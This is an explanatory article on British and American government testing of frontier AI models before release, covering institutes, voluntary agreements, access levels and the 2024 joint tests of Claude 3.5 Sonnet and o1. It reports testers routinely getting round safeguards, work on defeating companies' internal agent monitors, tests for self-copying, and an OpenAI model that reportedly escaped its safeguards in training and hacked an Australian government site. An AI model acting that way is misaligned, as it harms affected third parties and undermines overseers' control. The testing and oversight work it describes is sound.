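# Government testing of frontier AI models from another country before release

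## What testing before release involves, and who does it

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. The British government has regularly tested American models this way since 2024. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and published its earliest pre-release results jointly with a US government counterpart. Neither body can order a company to submit a model or prevent it from releasing one.

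Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of text and which can answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2024, explains how the institute chooses which models to test. It looks for models likely to match or beat the current best on general capabilities, and uses the computing power that went into training as one rough guide. The institute admitted that this approach could miss a dangerous system outside that group.

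### What the testers do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers assess how much a model could help someone attack computer networks or make chemical or biological weapons. They also test for skills that would let a model escape human control, such as copying itself onto other machines, and they try to break the safeguards developers build in.

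The cheapest method is a set of questions that a computer can mark. UK AISI's biology and chemistry sets each hold over 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates score roughly 40 to 50 percent. A high score does not show that anyone could do more harm with the model's help, so the institute also runs human uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet. In one study, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Hacking tests use practical tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text on a target computer or work its way through a simulated network, called a cyber range. Specialists also probe models by hand, which covers fewer topics in more depth.

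Testers have to finish all of this before the launch date, which the company sets. The 2024 post sorts the work into tiers. An automated first pass takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. Manual work on anything worrying takes one or two weeks, and full expert probing or an uplift study can take several weeks. To save time, UK AISI writes up its methods and drafts the report before it gets the model.

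This testing is not licensing. If testers find a fault, they tell the developer, who decides whether to fix it, postpone the launch or go ahead. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with car testing, in which a federal agency runs the crash tests, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. UK AISI has no power to prescribe standards. In 2024 it also judged the science too young for an outside tester to certify a system as safe.

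### How far in a tester can see

What a test can establish depends heavily on what the developer provides. Anyone with an account can test the public product without the developer's help, but they see the model as customers do, behind its safeguards: training that makes it refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring of users. Testing the public product can show whether the safeguards work, but it is a poor way to find out what the model can do, because a model that refuses a request might still be able to produce the dangerous answer. It also happens only after release. UK AISI still tests released models, partly to have figures to compare new ones with.

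To test a model earlier, a tester needs API access to an unreleased checkpoint, a version the developer saved during development. The tester sends requests to the developer's servers, so the model never leaves the company. In 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing at this stage gives the developer time to fix any problems the tester reports. But the tester cannot be sure how closely the checkpoint matches the model that the company will release. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on early "proxy" models to gain time, but said that how similar a proxy must be to the final model is an open question.

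When testing runs on the developer's servers, the developer could also record the test questions, and a model later trained on them would score well without being more capable. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries.

API access alone does not get round a model's refusals, so UK AISI also asks for a helpful-only model, a version with little or no refusal training, alongside the version meant for the public. It wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular subject), as a well-equipped criminal might. A tester with both versions can measure a capability and then how much of it the safeguards block. The US institute's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed on 5 May 2026, also allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital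 Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Even a helpful-only model may score below its real ability. Its score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and breaks up its tasks, and on how long the testers spend tuning it. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public software engineering benchmark by almost 40 percent over the strongest models with a minimal scaffold. A tester with two weeks may well not find the best scaffold. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

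Testers cannot learn some things from a model's output, such as how the company watches the AI agents it runs on its own systems, or what its own tests found. For these, they need internal documents, talks with the engineers, and signals from the company's monitors, the programs that check what its agents are doing. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions before and during a test, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat the internal monitors of frontier companies. However, the company chooses which of this evidence to show. UK AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train their top models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

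Holding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would give a tester the deepest access. The tester could run the model on its own machines, retrain it freely, study the computations inside it and repeat the whole test a year later, without the developer watching or consenting. But the weights do not include the classifiers and monitoring around the public product, or any record of how the company trained the model. A government that held them would also have to guard them against theft. UK AISI's 2024 list of what testers need extends to fine-tuning through an API but does not include the weights. Access and theft are not problems with open-weight models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to download.

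### The British institute

UK AISI has its origins in a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak said the speed of AI's progress had surprised even the company heads. On 26 October 2023 he announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. A day later, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* listed practices that the department hoped companies would adopt, including employing outsiders to attack their systems and find the weaknesses.

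At the end of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was a political commitment and did not give any government the right to require testing. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Peter Kyle, the department's secretary of state, described it to Parliament in terms of national security (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The new name changed the institute's emphasis more than its subject, since the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had included both safety and security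 from the beginning.

In May 2024 UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers. Two years later it had about 100 employees, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and many of the staff gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

The New York Times reports that the government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million). This is presumably a total over several years, because the Associated Press says the US institute's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which would put the British budget at about $80 million. On 24 October 2026, ahead of the Budget, the Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

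### The American institute and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) also dates from November 2023. It came out of an executive order by President Biden and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

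The body got its third name in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's official page for the body is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page does not give a date for the change, but late September or early October seems likely. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows a last edit on 30 September 2026, and the new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

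CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and has it assess both American AI systems and those of adversary countries. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". UK AISI can work with CAISI as long as it asks American companies for their models, but CAISI's instructions would probably require it to resist a British law that compelled those companies to provide them.

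The centre is small, and in late 2026 it was in some disorder. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials also told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the findings could now be softer on the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

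### Why the developer's country matters

Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. A government can regulate what companies sell on its territory, and the European Union has legal powers over AI models on its market. But an unreleased model is not yet on any market. It sits on servers the developer controls, and a foreign government usually has no legal right to see it.

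Testing also requires the company's consent and at least the acquiescence of its home government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the British arrangements as voluntary agreements with the developers. The home government doesn't need to sign anything, but a company that depends on its goodwill will be reluctant to ignore a request to stop. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after weeks of work with the US government and the companies. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence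 of any outcome".

The plainest reason for a government to want access on such terms is that a model's risks reach it whether or not it has any say over the model. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Australia was not the developer's home country. A test before release would not necessarily have caught this, but governments can learn from such tests what kinds of attack to prepare for. UK AISI passes its findings to Britain's national security agencies.

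The other reason is that governments would otherwise have to take the company's word. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the New York Times. The companies also benefit, because state testers can draw on what government agencies know about weapons and attackers, and UK AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can try to repair them.

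## The agreements of 2024 and their later revisions

Britain's access to American models depends on several sets of voluntary agreements. The British and American governments have agreed to cooperate, the American institute has signed agreements with individual developers, and the British government has separate arrangements with many of the same companies. Most of these are memoranda of understanding, which set out intended cooperation and normally create no legal duties. No published text requires a company to hand over a model before release. Most of what outsiders know about the terms on which testers get models in practice comes from press releases and officials' remarks.

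### The memorandum between the two governments

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The next day, the British government published a summary of the memorandum's key elements, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), rather than the full text.

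Under the memorandum, the two institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. They also plan to do joint technical research, explore staff exchanges and carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". The governments therefore planned a joint test after release but made no commitment to testing before it. Later in 2024, however, the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

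The clause on information is broader. The institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow. Donelan repeated the condition about contracts in her statement to Parliament two weeks later (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)). That condition could matter a great deal, because an institute gets an unreleased model only on terms that the developer accepts. A developer could use its contract with either the British or the American institute to stop that institute from sharing results with the other. Neither government has said how often that happens.

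The published summary gives no end date for the arrangement and no procedure for leaving it. It also leaves open who decides whether to publish a joint finding, and what happens if both institutes want to test the same model in the few weeks before its launch. The summary does not state the arrangement's legal status, but its main provisions describe what the partners "intend" to do, which is the usual wording of a document that courts cannot enforce.

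Both governments also committed to similar partnerships with other countries. Britain signed one with Australia, which was still setting up its own AI safety institute when the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) came out in May. The two countries aim to share information on new capabilities and risks, and on good testing practice. Australia can learn from British testers through the agreement, but can't use it to get a model from an American company.

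### The American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties also planned joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. NIST described the agreements as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry.

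Britain was not a party to either agreement, but the American institute planned to work "in close collaboration" with its British partners when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not say whether this would give the British access to the models, though they did not depend on it for access. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark pointed out after the announcement that UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release earlier that year. Anthropic released that model in June, two months before it had a published agreement with the American institute.

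Jackson describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST presented them as building on President Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments the leading developers had made to his administration. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the institute had a critical role in "defining U.S. leadership" in responsible AI development, and hoped the rest of the world would build on the framework.

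NIST announced the agreements in a press release, which does not reproduce them or name the people who signed. It does not define a "major" model or set a minimum number of days for testing. This is a serious gap, because a company could meet the announced wording by opening a model to testers two days before launch, too late even for an automated first pass. The press release also leaves out whether the institute would get a helpful-only model, what it had to keep confidential, and whether it could publish a finding the developer disliked.

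### Britain's own arrangements with the companies

The British government was asking for access to models before it had an institute to test them. At the Downing Street meeting of 2023, Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*. He announced the offer of early access at London Tech Week, an industry conference (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*).

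Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute* reports that by the end of the Bletchley summit in November, eight companies had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release. Three were the companies from Downing Street, and the other five were Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI and the French developer Mistral AI. The governments that backed the testing plan included the US, Canada, Japan, Singapore and several European states. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, called the agreement "a step in the right direction" but warned against relying on it. It argued that a dangerous model might escape from a laboratory before deployment, and that users could find or add capabilities after the test.

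The British government used the pledge as a reason not to legislate. When a parliamentary committee asked Donelan whether she expected an AI bill that session, she said no and pointed to the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

In 2024 Politico reported that the companies were not keeping to it. According to a summary of the report in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with UK AISI before deploying them, and only Google DeepMind had given access. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model available to the public. An article in the magazine Computing that May, reproduced in OpenUK (2024), claimed that the institute was not testing large language models at all.

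The claim in Computing is hard to reconcile with the institute's statement in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Politico's account fits that statement better, since the institute could have been testing only Google DeepMind's models. Either way, the complaint about Anthropic was out of date by the summer if Clark's account of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test is right. Part of the trouble was that the pledge to "deepen" access was vague. It set no deadline and didn't specify any model, so a company could release a system untested and still claim to be cooperating.

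The arrangements have since become more regular, although the government has revealed little about them. In a September 2026 letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro. That phrase does not specify how early the institute receives the models, in what form, or who approves the published results.

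### The British memoranda of 2025

In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and published them in full. Most of their content is about subjects other than testing.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is largely about using AI to improve public services and support British science and start-ups. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025, and the government published it the next day. It has one clause on security, under which Anthropic and the government will continue research through the company's existing partnership with UK AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. The clause does not mention access before release.

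OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July that Kyle had signed the next memorandum with its chief executive, Sam Altman. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers data centres and the use of AI in government, and has a section on exchanging technical information. OpenAI and the government agreed to work together on understanding capabilities and security risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with UK AISI through a new programme for sharing information, and joint work on safety research and safeguards. This memorandum, too, has no provision for pre-deployment testing.

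Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK government goes further. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which the government published on 11 December. Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more information with the institute, including on signs that AI progress is speeding up and on the technology's economic effects. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should expire around the end of 2028. Even this agreement does not define its central term, "priority", which could mean access before release or better access than other outside researchers get.

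All three memoranda are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, and Google DeepMind's version specifies existing or future ones. The parties can therefore also sign enforceable contracts, for example on confidentiality or on how testers must protect a model. Such contracts probably exist, since the UK–US memorandum also makes information sharing subject to contracts. But lawyers routinely add clauses like this, so the wording alone doesn't prove that they do.

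These memoranda combine testing with commerce. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* counted the OpenAI memorandum as the government's third major partnership with a big technology company that year, and described the government as courting AI developers. UK AISI belongs to the department that signed all three, and that department wants data centres, public-service tools and scientific software from the same companies whose models the institute examines. The texts address one side of this conflict, since Google DeepMind's participation should "neither advantage nor disadvantage" it in bidding for government work. They do not similarly protect the institute if it finds something that would embarrass a company from which the department hopes to benefit.

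Microsoft's case differs somewhat from these deals. Its public commitment to British testing dates from Bletchley, where it was one of the eight companies that agreed to deepen access. The pledge did not specify which models UK AISI would receive or when, and Microsoft's later agreement with the American institute is much more definite.

### Google DeepMind and the idea of a foreign model

Google DeepMind is based in London, but its models can be considered foreign when the British test them because the legal party to its memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. The US agency NIST also counted Google DeepMind among the "leading U.S. AI labs" when it announced an agreement with the company in 2026.

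For pre-deployment testing, where the researchers work matters less than who can decide to hand over the model and which government can put pressure on that person. Alphabet controls Google DeepMind, and the US government can regulate Alphabet. Parliament could presumably impose duties on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, more easily than on a company that only sells in Britain, but so far no British law requires developers to submit models.

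Google DeepMind's location in London may help UK AISI get access to its models. According to Politico's 2024 account, it was the only company that gave the institute early access. Its memorandum is also the only one that promises access to models. When Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke about the tests of October 2026, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. This doesn't show that location was the cause, since Google might cooperate for commercial reasons or because Hassabis takes an interest in safety. But it suggests that Britain's position would be weaker if it had to rely entirely on companies headquartered in California.

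### The technology deal of September 2025

In its memorandum, Google DeepMind also promised to support the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the British and American governments signed on 18 September 2025. The deal changed the terms on which the two institutes work together. Unlike the memorandum of April 2024, the deal is public in full, as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*.

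AI testing is a small part of the deal, which covers AI, nuclear power, quantum computing and mobile networks. The institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, appear in the last item of its list of AI projects. The governments intend to advance the partnership between them "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work on measurement and standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and exchange staff.

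The language on staff is a little firmer than in the 2024 memorandum, in which the institutes planned only to "explore" exchanges. But the clause doesn't include a joint testing exercise or a general commitment to share information. The 2025 deal doesn't cancel those earlier plans, because it states that it is not intended to alter existing agreements. Joint testing and information sharing may have been left out simply because the clause is short and the document is about industry. Their omission also fits the change in the American institute's purpose, which by then included promoting American technology abroad.

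The deal was also to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement between the two countries, so a trade dispute could delay cooperation on AI. Either government can end the deal by written notice, and if they can't agree on a date it lapses after 180 days. The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spending money. A ministerial working group was supposed to meet within six months of the deal taking effect. The group adds some political oversight of the institutes' work but doesn't give the testers more access.

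### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced American testing agreements to five. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the companies, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The August 2024 terms therefore no longer apply in their original form, and the public has seen neither version.

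The terms NIST described emphasize national security more than the 2024 announcement did. The agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. Officials from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Their involvement helps because a small institute can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon. According to NIST, developers were already frequently supplying models with weakened safeguards for testing.

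CAISI can't publish classified test results, and it can share them with UK AISI only if American secrecy rules permit. Britain is one of the closest intelligence partners of the United States, which should make sharing easier than with most countries. In 2024, NIST said it would prepare its feedback to companies together with UK AISI, but the 2026 announcement does not mention Britain. It is unclear whether that arrangement survived the renegotiation.

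CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but did not list them. The total covers evaluations under its agreements with developers, which allow testing both before and after release, so the 40 were not necessarily all pre-deployment tests. The total is also not directly comparable with UK AISI's figure of more than 30 systems by December 2025, because CAISI counted evaluations rather than systems, and an institute may evaluate the same system several times.

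### The White House's testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the change of policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

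The order allows the government to have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", compared with 90 days in an earlier plan. It directs agencies to design a classified process for measuring a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The order does not allow officials to turn the process into a licence. Developers who take part are to receive protection for their trade secrets and model weights, but the order leaves the details for later.

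The details of the administration's AI framework are still largely secret. An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by the start of August, but gave no information about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and had still not released the text on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

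Some information about the framework came from a closed meeting on 4 August between the Office of the National Cyber Director and more than ten companies. For now, the framework covers only closed models, not open-weight ones, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, which casts some doubt on the claim that the framework was final.

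The framework's voluntary status is also questionable. Mondaq suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, since a company that declines risks its reputation and attracts national security scrutiny. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. Events in June support her view. 高 reports that the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Britain has no comparable way to pressure an American developer.

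For Britain, the most important unanswered question is where a foreign institute comes in the order of access. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it may have to wait until the American government's 30 days are over. Otherwise, its access depends on what the company and the White House allow. No published agreement prevented the White House's reported request in September 2026 to withhold models from UK AISI. When access resumed in October, Narayan based his confidence on "the conversations we've had", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

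Leading developers signed a separate accord at the White House at the end of September, which also concerns outside checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by 31 January 2027. Under these plans, each company hires its own auditor, and none of the announced milestones includes government testers' access to unreleased models.

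## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

The published agreements of 2024 gave little detail about what form an unreleased model would take when testers received it, or what they would do with it. US AISI and UK AISI provided some of that detail in two technical reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, later, OpenAI's o1. They published the first report on 19 November 2024 and the second on 18 December.

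Both models are now obsolete. On its database page *o1*, the research group Epoch AI ranks o1 first of 86 tracked models at its release and 117th of 240 by June 2026. The reports are still useful because the institutes published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much the tests established.

### Britain's test of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

UK AISI had already tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own before Anthropic, an American company, released the model on 20 June 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, UK AISI tested a "near-final" version and shared its results with US AISI under the two governments' April 2024 memorandum.

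Anthropic's policy did not require the company to run its full internal tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model fell short of the fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of the computing power behind a model) that would have triggered them. Anthropic argued that regular testing was still worthwhile because the science was immature, and pointed to voluntary commitments it had made to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit. It classified the model at its AI Safety Level 2, meaning it saw no risk of catastrophic harm.

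Anthropic did not include any of the British results in the addendum. On 21 June, Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that UK AISI would publish some of them at some point. He called Anthropic's disclosure a rare move, and understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

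A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the British had probably received only the shallowest kind of access. Anthropic had used what it called internal techniques to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and the post reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. This is an argument from silence, and nobody has published the terms of access that would settle it. Whatever the access was, the post is right that users have far more time than testers to find out what a model can do, and that they will have better techniques later.

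### What the institutes received, and when

US AISI and UK AISI reported that they had "a limited period of access" to the upgraded Sonnet before release, and they used the same phrase for o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave no dates or number of days for either model. US AISI announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August and the company released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, so the American testers probably had less than eight weeks, and perhaps much less. Most of the published work was automated tests with some manual probing, which UK AISI's planning figures suggest would take two to four weeks.

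Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release. They published their report on Sonnet four weeks after its launch, and their report on o1 after 13 days.

US AISI and UK AISI tested pre-release versions of both models. They identified their Sonnet by the name of the version that Anthropic later sold, but warned that an updated version might produce different findings, so readers can't tell how close the tested checkpoint was to the product. OpenAI (2024) similarly wrote in its o1 system card, a safety document published on the day of release, that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model".

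Sonnet came with its built-in safeguards, which the institutes tried to defeat. US AISI also had a helpful-only version that Anthropic had not made public, so by the autumn at least one of the institutes had more than the most basic access. The November report mentions this version only in an appendix, where US AISI explains that it used the model to grade answers in the safeguard test because an ordinary model might have refused to grade harmful material. The institutes did not report whether they also used this version to measure capabilities. If they didn't, refusals could have lowered some scores.

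The o1 checkpoint lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. A test of its safeguards would therefore have been nearly pointless, which is probably why the institutes didn't run one.

The early version of o1 often failed to call tools correctly or to format its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the software to recover from errors. After running the full set of tests, they found that some faults remained, so they used practice tasks to reduce them and then ran all the tests again. US AISI and UK AISI still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version of o1, including the one released to the public.

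### How the tests worked

For most tasks the institutes set the model up as an agent, meaning that it could take a series of actions towards a goal. Their scaffold ran a simple loop:

1. It sent the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of all the steps so far.
2. The model replied with a proposed action, usually after some written reasoning.
3. The scaffold turned the proposal into a command, ran it in an isolated virtual environment and added the result to the record.

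The loop continued until the model solved the task or reached its step limit. The model could run commands in a Linux shell, run Python programs and edit files. For hacking tasks it also had Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency for reverse-engineering software.

Before the scored runs, staff tried the model on separate practice tasks and read the results for faults in their own set-up, because a broken tool could make the model look less capable than it was. In UK AISI's hacking tests of Sonnet, for example, the Python tool kept timing out until staff fixed it, which helped to raise the score.

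Hacking scores depend on how many tries a model gets. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in ten attempts, so it is never lower than Pass@1. Pass@10 makes sense for hacking because an attacker can easily see whether a break-in has worked, and try again if it hasn't.

The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which they calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the model's task scores by the square root of the number of tasks (in December, of that number minus one). With 40 tasks and a success rate of about a third, the standard error is between seven and eight percentage points. It mainly indicates how much the result might have changed with a different selection of tasks. It leaves out the effect of a different scaffold, which could easily be larger.

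The institutes ran the same tests on reference models that were already public, because a new model that does no better than one anybody can use probably adds little danger in that area. For Sonnet, the reference models were the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and US AISI also used o1-preview in some tests. For o1, the institutes added the upgraded Sonnet. In November they had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, which may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. The institutes defended this as the cautious choice because it was more likely to exaggerate an advance by the new model than to hide one.

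### Who tested what

The institutes ran independent tests and helped each other improve the methods and interpret the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel, which is fair. US AISI relied heavily on public benchmarks, while UK AISI used more of its own tasks. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

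The table below gives the main results. Figures in brackets are for the best reference model, and figures after ± are one standard error. UK AISI showed the uncertainty of these totals only as error bars on charts.

| Domain and model | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, Sonnet | 1,166 multiple-choice questions in five sets: below human experts on three sets, level on one, slightly above on one | Not published |
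| Biology, o1 | Same five sets: below human experts on four, level on one | Not published |
| Cyber, Sonnet | 40 tasks. Pass@10: 32.5% (35%). Pass@1: 26.5% ± 6.6 (25.8% ± 6.5) | Pass@10 on 29 non-expert tasks: 90% (82%). On 14 apprentice tasks: 36% (29%) |
| Cyber, o1 | 40 tasks. Pass@10: 45% ± 8.0 (35% ± 7.6). Pass@1: 34.5% ± 7.1 (29.8% ± 6.9) | Pass@10 on non-expert tasks: 79% (90%). On 13 apprentice tasks: 36% (46%) |
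| Software and AI development, Sonnet | 9 tasks. Average score: 57.3% ± 7.3 (46.2% ± 5.3) | Software engineering: 66% (64%). Machine learning: 5% (0%). General reasoning: 47% (35%) |
| Software and AI development, o1 | 9 tasks. Average score: 47.7% ± 4.0 (48.7% ± 6.9) | Software engineering: 50% (67%). Machine learning: 2% (2%). General reasoning: 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards, Sonnet | Testers got round them in most cases | Testers got round them routinely |
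| Safeguards, o1 | Not tested | Not tested |

### Biology

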